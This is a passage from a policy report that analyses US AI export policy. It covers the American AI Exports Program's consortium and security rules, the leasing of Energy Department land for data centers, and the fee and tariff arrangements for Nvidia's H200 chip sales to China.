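5. applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or defense

A buyer does not have to choose every layer. The department also promised to interpret the layers broadly, so a package need not include a new data center or even a shipment of chips.

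One company, the "anchor member", leads each consortium and deals with the government. It must be an American company with an American ultimate parent, so the US subsidiary of a Korean or German company can join a consortium but cannot lead it. The biggest supplier in each layer, measured by value, must also be a member, so a consortium that buys most of its hardware from Nvidia must include Nvidia.

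The department presumes that a package has enough American hardware if US content makes up at least 51% of its value. It defines US content by where manufacturing takes place, which makes the threshold hard to meet because TSMC makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan. If a package had $100 million of hardware, including $60 million of Taiwanese-made chips, its US content could not exceed 40% unless the department counted Nvidia's American design work. The department can still accept such a package, because it asks only for "reasonable efforts" and missing the threshold does not automatically disqualify a proposal.

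The rules for models are stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51% of any company that owns a model in the package, unless the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. An open-weight model qualifies if an American-owned company deploys, secures and supports it, but the department excludes open models from companies based in or controlled by a "country of concern". An American company could therefore build a package around a French open model, but not around one from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

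The term "country of concern" comes from the 2026 defense authorization act and includes China. A company based in, or majority-owned from, one of these countries cannot be a member, subcontractor or local partner. The rule for model owners omits the word "majority", so even a minority Chinese stake might disqualify a developer. The hardware rules are looser in one respect. Consortia must disclose products from suppliers in countries of concern, which implies that some Chinese parts may remain in a package as long as the Chinese company is not a member or subcontractor.

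CyberScoop pointed out that foreign companies can take part despite the program's name. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can even be the main hardware supplier or provide the models. The department calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise" and allows it this role only in packages for its home country. A French developer could supply the models in a package for France, for example, but not for Morocco. The commerce secretary must first decide that including the company serves the American national interest.

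This exception may appeal to governments that want their own AI industry, as Malaysia's does. But few countries have a company that could fill the role, and most of those that do are rich.

### Which protections the government asked for

Most of the firm requirements concern who owns and makes the technology. The table sorts the main ones by kind of condition.

| Requirement | Kind of condition | How firm it is |
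| --- | --- | --- |
| American anchor member | Commercial | Firm |
| Products or services in all five layers | Commercial | Firm, but the department interprets the layers broadly |
| 51% US content in hardware | Commercial | A presumption, with exceptions |
| Models at least 51% American-owned | Commercial, with some security value | Exceptions for open-weight models and national champions |
| Target market, foreign competition and national interest | Commercial | Applicants make their own case |
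| No members, subcontractors or local partners from countries of concern | Security and diversion; also excludes commercial rivals | Firm |
| Hardware from countries of concern | Security | Disclosure only |
| Privacy and cybersecurity measures | Security | A description, which officials weigh |
| Who will build, own and operate the system | Security and diversion | A high-level explanation |
| Sensitive items, destinations and uses, and a compliance program | Diversion | A description; buyers can be unknown |
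| Compliance with export controls and related laws | Diversion | Firm, but already required by law |

The cybersecurity requirement allows for frameworks other than American standards. The anchor member must describe the privacy and security measures that will protect the software and AI systems in the package. It must also name the American cybersecurity standards these measures would meet, "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market". In deciding on a proposal, the department considers whether the package covers the cybersecurity layer and "advances outcomes consistent with American standards".

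The department gives two examples of such standards, both from NIST, the federal standards agency. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework lists broad goals, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, and leaves the methods to each organization. The more specific NIST Special Publication 800-53B sorts security controls into baselines for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. The department does not say which baseline a package should meet. A consortium can also propose a comparable foreign framework in place of the NIST standards.

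A proposal could therefore answer the question by promising security as strict as the diffusion framework's, or much weaker. The exports program has no equivalent of the framework's yearly outside assessments or its limits on copying model weights, and the department did not ask for audits or regular reports after it selects a package.

One defense of this approach is that packages can range from office applications to data centers, and a requirement such as guard patrols would not suit both. Export licensing also still applies, so BIS can attach detailed conditions to particular chip shipments. But most chip shipments to countries such as Malaysia needed no license. For packages aimed at those countries, the application was the government's best opportunity to ask for stronger security, and the government asked applicants only to describe their security measures.

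The diversion requirements have a similar gap. A pre-set consortium often has no customers yet, so officials cannot check them until there is a deal. In the meantime, the department accepts preliminary information on the likely destinations and uses to speed up later license reviews.

The program has no safety condition. The department did not require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, share test results or describe their safety practices. The rules for the model layer concern ownership, and the cybersecurity layer covers protecting AI systems from attack. A model with dangerous abilities could therefore meet every written requirement if an American company owned it and secured it against attack.

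Officials must consider a proposal's "national security posture", including "other risk-mitigation considerations", and could use that phrase to ask about a model's abilities. But applicants cannot know whether they will. The department also gave CAISI, its center for testing models, no role in reviewing packages.

### The national interest decision

After consulting the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office, the commerce secretary selects packages based on whether they serve the national interest. Officials consider how well each package meets the program's requirements, advances the order's goals, handles national security risks and aligns with cybersecurity standards.

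The department does not score or rank proposals, and it can weigh these factors differently from case to case. It set no limit on the number of packages and said it would select every proposal it found to be in the national interest. A consortium therefore does not have to beat its rivals, so it has little reason to offer better security than they do. A limit could have led consortia to compete partly on security.

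This much discretion could help with unusual cases. A small health care package for Kenya and a large data center for Japan carry different risks, and a fixed formula might handle both badly. But this discretion also makes decisions hard for outsiders to judge. The department could select a consortium for its excellent security, a strategic market or a large promised sale, and the rules do not require it to publish its reasons.

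The department can change the rules through a later notice, so it could still add model testing or audits. The April rules include no procedure for removing a package from the program. However, the government promises support only when it serves the US interest, so officials could stop promoting a package.

### What selected companies get

Selection puts a package on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign buyers. The companies can also receive one or more of the following:

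- introductions to foreign officials and support for particular deals
- a place at program events
- priority in the review of related export licenses
- priority when officials refer them to federal lenders

In the same notice, the U.S. Department of Commerce said that selection does not guarantee a license, financing, official support for a deal or a buyer. It also reserved the right to help competitors outside the program. The department's wording on the program's website sounds firmer: selected groups "receive prioritized processing" of license applications at BIS.

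Priority licensing is most useful for exports to countries where chips need a license, such as Saudi Arabia. A package built on cloud services from American data centers may gain nothing from it. BIS could process applications faster without weakening license conditions, but it would have to keep officials from approving an export because another part of the Commerce Department had promoted it.

The program has no lending fund of its own. Companies can ask for loans, guarantees, equity investment, insurance or feasibility studies, and officials pass these requests to other agencies. The main ones have different jobs:

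- The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans.
- The International Development Finance Corporation invests in projects abroad and insures them against political risks.
- The Trade and Development Agency pays for early project planning, such as feasibility studies.

Each agency applies its own legal limits and lending standards. This protects taxpayers from weak projects, but it also means that selection gives a company a better introduction to a lender, with no guarantee of financing. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* notes that federal support also comes through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, the interagency body named in the Action Plan.

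### From 78 applications to 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports*, 2026). Commerce official David Fogel said in July that this was three times what the department had expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State departments did not have enough staff for their growing commercial work.

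The department announced its selections on November 16, about eight weeks later than planned. It had intended to check each proposal within 14 business days and decide within another 60 calendar days, so a complete proposal filed on the last day should have had an answer by about September 20. By the time of the announcement, the department had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, in line with the "Super Intelligence" order. The National AI Center, which received the applications, had become the National SI Center. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes the center as the main national gateway for exporting the technology.

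The department selected 33 packages, or 42% of the number of applications. These have 19 anchor companies, because several companies lead more than one package, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The anchors include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, the data company Snowflake, the business software company Salesforce and Armada, which calls itself a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company" (Armada, 2026).

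The anchors alone are a poor guide to who will profit, because Nvidia could supply chips to many packages without leading one, and OpenAI could do the same with its models. Applicants also chose their target markets. Each had to name at least one country or regional bloc, describe the foreign competition there and explain why its offer would serve American interests.

Salesforce's package shows how broadly the department interprets "full stack", because a foreign ministry could buy it as a service without importing any Nvidia chips. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the package runs on Hyperforce, the company's cloud system on American infrastructure, and manages data with Informatica software. Its AI agents use models from Salesforce and other companies.

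The main concerns with a package like this are how well Salesforce protects its customers' data and who can use the service. There is little risk of chip smuggling. A package that put thousands of chips in a foreign data center would need much stronger physical security and customer checks, but the April rules asked both kinds of applicant for the same sort of description.

Stan also reported that the administration was expected to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as "AI national champions". That plan is separate from the program's similarly named exception for foreign companies.

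In June 2026, two weeks before applications closed, an export control on Anthropic showed that the government could also undermine its own packages. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said companies would have to plan for a government decision suddenly making a layer of their package unavailable. He thought joining the program was still worthwhile and that the episode might not be repeated. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) also reported that the White House defended the control as part of an effort to "balance" innovation and national security.

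Foreign buyers may see this risk differently. A hospital system that depends on one American model cannot quickly replace it, even if the government had a good reason for its decision. A package that works with several models would reduce the risk but also weaken the lock-in that supporters of the export drive hope for.

### Whether the program changes any deals

A month after the call for proposals, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and his co-author Tawil published the most detailed criticism of the program, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, in Just Security. They argued that the program might mostly get credit for deals American companies would have made anyway. They agreed with its aim of competing with China but thought officials had left the main strategic choices to whichever companies applied.

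Their test is "additionality," or whether federal support changes what happens. They pointed out that the first project marketed under the program was an AI data center in South Korea, a close ally whose companies already work with American suppliers. They argued that officials could do more in large countries that might otherwise choose Chinese systems. They wanted the department to publish a list of priority markets and to ask each applicant what obstacle was blocking its deal and how federal help would remove it.

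They also criticized the vague national interest test, which the department explained in fewer than 70 words. They warned that official American branding could put off governments that fear dependence on Washington. France, for example, hosted its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over possible American access, and eventually switched to a French supplier.

The criticism of the market guidance is a little too strong. The department said a proposal would generally have a stronger case if the market had real demand and American support could affect a choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. That is close to the test the critics want, but it is only a preference, and the department can select a package for any foreign market. The department also relies on applicants to describe the competition they face, and they have an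 obvious reason to exaggerate the Chinese threat.

The administration has defended the program in more general terms. Fogel called the contest with China "a race America has to win". In *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, tied American leadership in AI to exports to allies. If the goal is for allies to use as much American AI as possible, a sale to South Korea counts as a success whether or not it needed government help.

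The large number of applications also does not show whether companies need the program to win deals. A company that expected to win its deals alone would still have reason to apply, because applying takes only some staff time and selection might bring faster licenses and access to foreign ministers.

The department's usual measure of success has the same weakness. In October 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credited the department's support for American bidders, across all kinds of exports, with $383 billion in deals since January 2025, compared with $73.4 billion in the same period of the Biden administration. This figure counts deals that officials supported but does not show how many would have failed without that support. If the department measures AI exports the same way, it will have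 a reason to back large, safe deals with companies that are already winning.

Better evidence would come from deals that had stalled before officials stepped in, or from buyers who had a serious Chinese offer. The planned American counteroffer to Huawei in Egypt would be a much better test than South Korea. But the critics acknowledge that a deal may need a lot of federal help because the project makes no commercial sense.

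### Support for single deals

The U.S. Department of Commerce scheduled a second way into the program, for "on-demand" consortia, to open on November 30, 2026. According to the program's website, an on-demand consortium forms around a particular export opportunity and has to supply only the layers that the deal requires. A small company with a medical application, for example, could join a deal without finding partners for chips and data systems.

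Winter-Levy and Tawil preferred this approach because officials can ask whether a real buyer has the money, whether a Chinese company is bidding and what has prevented a sale. They also suggested making support depend on customer checks, cybersecurity requirements and measures against chip smuggling. These conditions would be easier to apply to a known buyer than to a package with no set destination.

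Partial packages could also weaken security, because a consortium that sells only chips and servers would not need to include the cybersecurity layer required in every pre-set package. The department could prevent this by requiring a security plan from every consortium. For large chip orders in countries where no license is required, this requirement would be one of the few chances to set terms before delivery.

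### Pax Silica

The Commerce Department promotes packages to buyers, and the State Department works on the supply chain for those packages through the Pax Silica initiative. In August 2026, two months after 35 countries signed the Pax Silica joint statement, the State Department launched a program under the initiative to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

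The two efforts support each other because a partner that supplies minerals or chipmaking equipment may also buy American AI, and American diplomats can discuss both with the same government. The administration has also signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals. State Department official Caleb Orr said these help American companies obtain resources and reduce dependence on China, IANS reported in July.

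Pax Silica could give the exports program some of the security standards it lacks. G42 has presented its assurance framework for American chips as a project for Pax Silica. If partner governments adopted a common version of the framework with independent audits, the Commerce Department could require it in every package that places large numbers of chips abroad. A consortium selling in several countries would then follow one set of rules, and buyers would find it harder to shop for the American supplier with the lightest security terms.

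## Federal land for data centers

A company building a data center in the United States may want federal land that already has power lines, water and fiber cables. President Biden tried to use Executive Order 14141 to get security and safety commitments from AI developers in return for such land. He signed it on January 14, 2025, the day before BIS published the diffusion framework. President Trump revoked it six months later with Executive Order 14318, one of the three orders that accompanied the AI Action Plan. The Energy Department has since offered land at several nuclear sites, on terms it largely set itself.

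### Biden's terms for tenants

Under Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the Defense and Energy departments each had to look for at least three sites for "frontier AI data centers", meaning ones powerful enough to develop a model about as good as the best of its time. The departments had until June 30, 2025, to choose developers. Biden wanted construction to start by January 2026 and the data centers to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

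The departments would judge applicants on 16 criteria and offer the winners leases with ten required terms. One term required tenants to follow technical standards for protecting their buildings, equipment and data, including model weights, against hackers, intruders and compromised suppliers. NIST and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards. The Defense Department also had a year to write regulations to protect computing hardware on its sites. These had to draw on FedRAMP's high-impact standards and include penalties, and the Energy Department had to impose nearly the same rules on its own tenants. Biden's security requirements were roughly the same kind that BIS wanted large chip buyers abroad to meet.

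Anyone who owned or operated a frontier data center on the land also had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. The memorandum would "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" to assess whether models developed, modified, run or stored at the site posed national security or other significant risks. Neither the diffusion framework nor the exports program has a safety condition this clear.

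The condition was still fairly weak. Biden did not name any tests or set a passing score, and a developer whose model did badly had no duty to delay or change it. The condition could also have been hard to apply to cloud companies, which can sign a memorandum but may have no right to show officials their customers' models.

The terms also required tenants to take part in regular assessments of their models' implications for national security, and to offer models to the government for national security work at market prices or better. Tenants had to report who was financing the data center and the models, and limit the role of any investor that the departments objected to on security grounds.

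A tenant needed enough new clean power to run the whole data center, matched hour by hour. A company that buys as much solar power in a year as it uses can still run on gas at night. Hourly matching would have ruled that out, so tenants would have needed a lot of storage or a steady source such as nuclear or geothermal power. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

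Tenants also had to cover all costs, including environmental reviews, new transmission lines, fair market rent and the eventual removal of the buildings. In the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order* (2025), Biden promised that the program would not impose new costs on American families and that small businesses and startups would get some of the new capacity.

Labor standards were a criterion for selecting applicants but not a condition of the lease. Applicants could improve their chances by promising to pay prevailing wages, hire registered apprentices or sign a labor agreement before construction, but a company with weak labor plans could still have won.

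The departments could also soften the lease terms somewhat, because they had to require them only to the extent that their legal powers allowed it and the terms were consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest.

### What Trump's order kept

Trump's order, in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), was meant to ease "Federal regulatory burdens". Data centers and their suppliers qualify for its benefits if they meet any one of four tests:

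- the main sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
- the project adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand
- the project protects national security
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it

The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so every data center project meets the 100-megawatt test. The $500 million test matters mainly for suppliers, such as chip factories, power plants and makers of gas turbines.

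Trump told the Commerce Department to set up financial support for qualifying projects. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says this support could include loans, grants and tax incentives. He also told agencies to find and create more exemptions from detailed environmental review. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies will presume that the funding alone does not trigger a review. They will also do one study of how common construction work affects endangered species, covering the next ten years, instead of one for each project. Some of these changes also help developers on private land.

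Trump told the Interior and Energy departments to offer federal sites for data centers, and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping a base and its people safe, which has little to do with preventing the theft of model weights. Trump kept none of Biden's conditions in full, but he did not forbid agencies from including similar terms in their leases. The table therefore also shows what the Energy Department asked of applicants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, three months later.

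| Condition under Biden's order | Trump's order | Oak Ridge applicants, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security standards, including for model weights | Weakened to general wording about military land | A security plan, which officials would refine after selection |
| Agreement with the AI Safety Institute on evaluating models | Dropped | Not among the 17 parts of the project plan |
| Disclosure and limits on investors | Dropped | Detailed disclosure and majority American ownership |
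| New clean power, matched by the hour | Dropped | New power of any type, or a plan to work with a new power project in the region |
| Tenant pays all costs | Weakened by offers of loans, grants and tax incentives | Project must work without federal money, apart from possible loans |
| Labor standards (selection criterion) | Dropped | A workforce plan on jobs, hiring and training |
| Use of American-made advanced chips, or a plan to adopt them | Dropped | Domestic suppliers may count in an applicant's favor |

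### From 16 candidate sites to a few developers

The Energy Department had started looking for tenants before Trump revoked Biden's order. In April 2025, its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 possible sites and kept Biden's target of having data centers running by the end of 2027. It cited an executive order that Trump had signed in January, not Biden's. Most of its questions for companies were about land, power, cooling and money, and it listed cybersecurity and physical security among the possible challenges.

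In July, the Department of Energy chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It hoped to select partners by the end of 2025, according to its announcement, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*.

Idaho was the first site to open for applications, in September 2025. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that the local Energy Department office had identified nearly 44,000 acres for possible leasing and that the department planned to choose developers by December 19. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) told clients that tenants would pay rent mostly in cash and get no funding through the program. The department does not appear to have announced a developer for Idaho by early December 2026.

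Oak Ridge had much less land, about 245 acres in two areas. One includes the site of K-25, a mile-long plant that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs and is now part of a national historical park. Any new building there would have had to show visitors how big the old plant was. Companies submitted proposals by the December 2025 deadline, but *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds, August 2026) reported that the department is turning them down for now. A spokesman said the department would focus on leases in Kentucky and Ohio, and gave no other reason.

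In March 2026, the department announced a data center project at the Ohio site, Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant like Paducah, according to *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). Portsmouth was not one of the four sites the department chose in July 2025.

Paducah has the largest plan of the original four sites. In July 2026, the Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and NextEra Energy to build 2 gigawatts of gas power and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the private investment totals more than $100 billion and construction is expected to finish in 2031. State regulators still had to approve the power agreement. At the ratio used earlier for Abu Dhabi,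 500,000 chips per gigawatt, the campus could hold about 900,000 chips, though newer chips may use more power.

In July 2026, the department picked the engineering company Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases at Savannah River, where the United States once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Amentum plans a 1-gigawatt data center that would run first on gas and later on advanced nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

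None of the four sites appears to have a working data center under the program yet. The department was still trying to complete and sign the Paducah and Portsmouth leases in late August 2026.

Federal land may also help developers get around local resistance. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of press coverage, describes this as one of the administration's aims. Both counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year bans on new data centers, but the bans do not apply inside the city. Local zoning rules do not apply to the federal parcel beside Oak Ridge's national laboratory, although the department promised to coordinate with local governments.

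### Security terms at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy's solicitation for Oak Ridge, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), contains the most detailed public terms. Applicants had to submit a security plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. After choosing a tenant, officials would work with it to improve the plan, using "existing standards" that the solicitation does not name. They would keep reviewing security throughout the lease, and could demand changes or end the lease if a serious risk remained.

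Unlike a fixed list, this approach lets officials respond to new kinds of attack and to differences between sites. A data center next to a national laboratory, for example, needs different protection from one in an industrial park. But applicants did not have to commit to a known minimum, such as FedRAMP High or a limit on copying model weights. They also had little reason to compete on security, because the plan was one of 17 parts of the project plan, which was one of the two least important of the five selection factors. The most important factors were what the government would receive in return and whether the applicant had enough money.

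The terms on foreign influence are much stricter. A tenant must have majority American ownership and control, and no company on BIS's Entity List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies may take part. Throughout the lease, tenants must give advance notice of changes such as a new director, a loan from a Chinese company, or Chinese equipment that will connect to the internet. The department can require them to remove a partner or end the lease, and its decision after a foreign-influence review is final.

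These rules protect the site against a hostile owner or supplier, but less against hostile customers. Tenants need permission to sublet, but a company that rents computing time over the network probably isn't a subtenant, so it could use the chips without that permission. Although applicants had to describe who would use the data center, officials asked mainly to judge whether the project would have enough paying customers.

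None of the 17 parts of the project plan requires a tenant to say how it tests its models, whether it will share results with CAISI or what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The department has not announced any such requirement for Paducah or Savannah River either. Officials may enter the property at reasonable times, but this does not include access to the models.

### Should a lease cover AI safety?

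Supporters of Trump's approach want data centers built quickly, and they object that every extra lease term takes time to negotiate and gives developers another reason to choose private land. This objection is strong against Biden's clean power rule, because Paducah's gas plants would have failed it without carbon capture and new nuclear reactors take years to build. It is much weaker against model evaluations, because an agreement with a testing agency does not delay the delivery of electrical transformers.

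The department's schedule also suggests that the evaluation term was not the main obstacle. Even without Biden's conditions, the department announced its choices for Paducah and Savannah River about seven months later than it had hoped, and construction at Paducah will end four years after the original target for operation. Power supply and local approvals probably matter more. The department also reported "enormous interest" in its April 2025 request for information, when Biden's order was still in force. This is only weak evidence that companies would have accepted his terms, because responding took little effort and they may have expected Trump to revoke the order.

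A better argument against lease conditions is that such requirements belong in a general law. The danger from a model does not depend on who owns the land under the servers. A testing term at Paducah would not bind a competitor on private land in Texas, and a developer that disliked the tests could build there instead. Tests can also go out of date quickly, while the department expected data centers at Oak Ridge to operate for ten years or more.

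Biden's order partly addressed both problems. It left the evaluations to the AI Safety Institute, so the tests could change without a new lease. It also covered models that developers trained elsewhere but ran or stored on federal land. A company that trained a model in Texas and served customers from Paducah would still have come under the agreement.

The main argument for using leases is that the government can act now, without waiting for Congress, because the Energy Department already has legal authority to lease its land. A signed lease is also harder to abandon than a developer's voluntary commitment. The department's laboratories have extensive expertise in nuclear weapons, which makes it a good candidate to help test whether models could assist someone trying to build one.

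The department's terms go beyond matters that affect the land. Some possible clauses at Oak Ridge cover controlling invasive plants and preventing wildfires, but the department also wants to know about a tenant's new directors and foreign loans, for decades if necessary. If it can ask about those, it could also ask how the tenant tests its AI models.

This would be somewhat harder at Paducah, because Brookfield will run the data center and its customers will probably bring the models. The department would have to require Brookfield to include testing terms in its customer contracts. That seems manageable, since a campus of this size may have only a few large customers, but Brookfield would need to know about the requirement before it signs the contracts.

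The government has the most bargaining power before it signs the lease. Once a company has spent tens of billions of dollars on a site, it will resist new terms. Even if the leases required model tests, few officials would close a data center over a missed one, so they would need smaller penalties they were willing to use, such as fines or limits on expansion.

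## Chip sales to China in return for a share of revenue

When the Trump administration let Nvidia sell AI chips to China, it asked for a share of the revenue, first 15% and later 25%. In other deals, it asked Gulf governments for investment and data center tenants for rent. Between April 2025 and January 2026, it blocked one chip, allowed it again, and then allowed a far more powerful one. China kept most of these chips out, and by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

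### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, keeping it within the 2023 limits. Its TPP is about 2,400, less than a sixth of an H100's. But its memory is faster, so it is good at running trained models.

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to ship H20 chips to China. The company had already sold $4.6 billion worth of them that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments.

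In July, Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, and said he had first asked for 20%. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it.

The government probably collected very little from the H20. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter ending July 27. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion the next quarter, but that the company left these sales out of its forecast because of "geopolitical issues". Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia chips.

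On December 8, 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200's total processing performance is almost seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security posted the rule for these sales on January 13, 2026. By then, David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

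| Date | Decision | Legal form | Payment to the government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 9, 2025 | License required for the H20 | Notice to Nvidia | None |
| July 2025 | H20 licenses promised | Assurance to Nvidia | None announced |
| August 2025 | H20 licenses granted | Individual licenses | 15% of revenue, with no published rule |
| December 8, 2025 | H200 sales to be allowed | Announcement by Trump | 25% |
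| January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 licenses | BIS rule | None in the rule |
| January 15, 2026 | Duty on certain advanced chips | Presidential proclamation | 25% of import value |

### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) previously presumed it would deny applications to send such chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips, such as the B200, are well over the limit.

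The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries and for shipments to Chinese companies' data centers abroad, and it did not explain the difference. ByteDance therefore has a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia, where American officials could inspect them more easily.

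An exporter's total sales of a chip to China and Macau, measured in computing power, may not exceed half of its sales of that chip to American customers since launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could sell 500,000 to China. This limit was probably loose from the start, because it counts all past American sales. It also applies to each chip separately, so AMD has its own allowance and BIS set no ceiling on China's total.

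The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American users' chips. An exporter can easily certify this for H200s already in a warehouse, but it would be much harder for newly made ones, which compete with the B200 for memory.

An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal has to run tests in the United States on a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips match their description. This guards against an exporter shipping more powerful chips than it declared, which seems a fairly small risk with a company as closely watched as Nvidia.

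The remaining conditions mostly concern diversion:

- Military, intelligence and weapons users may not receive the chips or use them over a network, and neither may companies on BIS's blacklist.
- The buyer must describe how it screens its customers.
- The exporter must list every planned cloud customer from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its cloud customers may give model weights trained on the chips to anyone whom the exporter did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

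Read literally, the last condition would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from publishing the weights of a model it trained on H200s. Alibaba publishes many of its models, and BIS did not mention open models in the rule.

BIS asked only for a description of the buyer's physical security measures and set no minimum standard for them. It also did not ask for tests of the models that buyers train. BIS said it would routinely check exporters' certifications, but its officers cannot visit a data center in China without the Chinese government's cooperation. A company that misuses the chips could lose future licenses, but this matters less to a buyer whose government already wants it to switch suppliers.

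### How the payment became an import duty

The US Constitution bans export taxes: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exporters because the charge was a percentage of the cargo's value and did not reflect the cost of the government's services. A 15% share of H20 revenue looks a lot like that charge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a second obstacle because it bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application.

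The administration would have had a weak case that the payment was a bargain and not a tax, because Nvidia could not sell without a license and so had little choice but to agree. A better argument is that an H20 sent straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen is never exported from an American state, so the constitutional ban may not apply. That argument would not affect the ban on license fees, which does not depend on the route. The dispute was unlikely to reach a court, because the companies that agreed to pay wanted the licenses and few others would have had the right to sue.

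For the H200, Trump used an import duty, which Congress can authorize. His proclamation, in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), relies on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a 1962 law that lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists the H200 and MI325X among the chips it covers. BIS did not mention a payment in its own rule, but the two documents work together:

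1. TSMC makes an H200 in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings it to the United States, because BIS will consider only chips that a lab has tested there and that leave from there.
3. Customs charges 25% of the chip's value when it enters the country.
4. The lab tests a sample from the shipment, and Nvidia exports the chips to China under its license.
5. Nvidia cannot get the duty back. Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they re-export, but Trump ruled this out.

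Nvidia probably could not avoid the duty by testing the chips in a foreign trade zone, a site where companies can keep goods that have not formally entered the country. BIS requires the testing to take place inside US customs territory, and these zones are legally outside it.

Trump exempted chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer and industrial uses, and government from the 25% tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* therefore describes the tariff as applying to chips not intended for use in the United States. In practice, this is close to an export tax. The government can reply that the tariff is due on entry, before any export, and that it would also apply to chips kept in the country for non-exempt uses.

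The official justification is weaker. Trump found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, but an H200 bound for China does not add to that dependence. It enters the country only because BIS requires it to stop at an American lab first. A court might still defer to the president on national security.

The duty may also bring in less than the 25% share of sales that Trump announced. Customs applies the duty to the chip's value at import, which could be lower than the price the Chinese buyer pays.

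### What the United States licensed and what China let in

Nvidia received its first license, for a small number of H200s, in February 2026, according to Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February*. By May, the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

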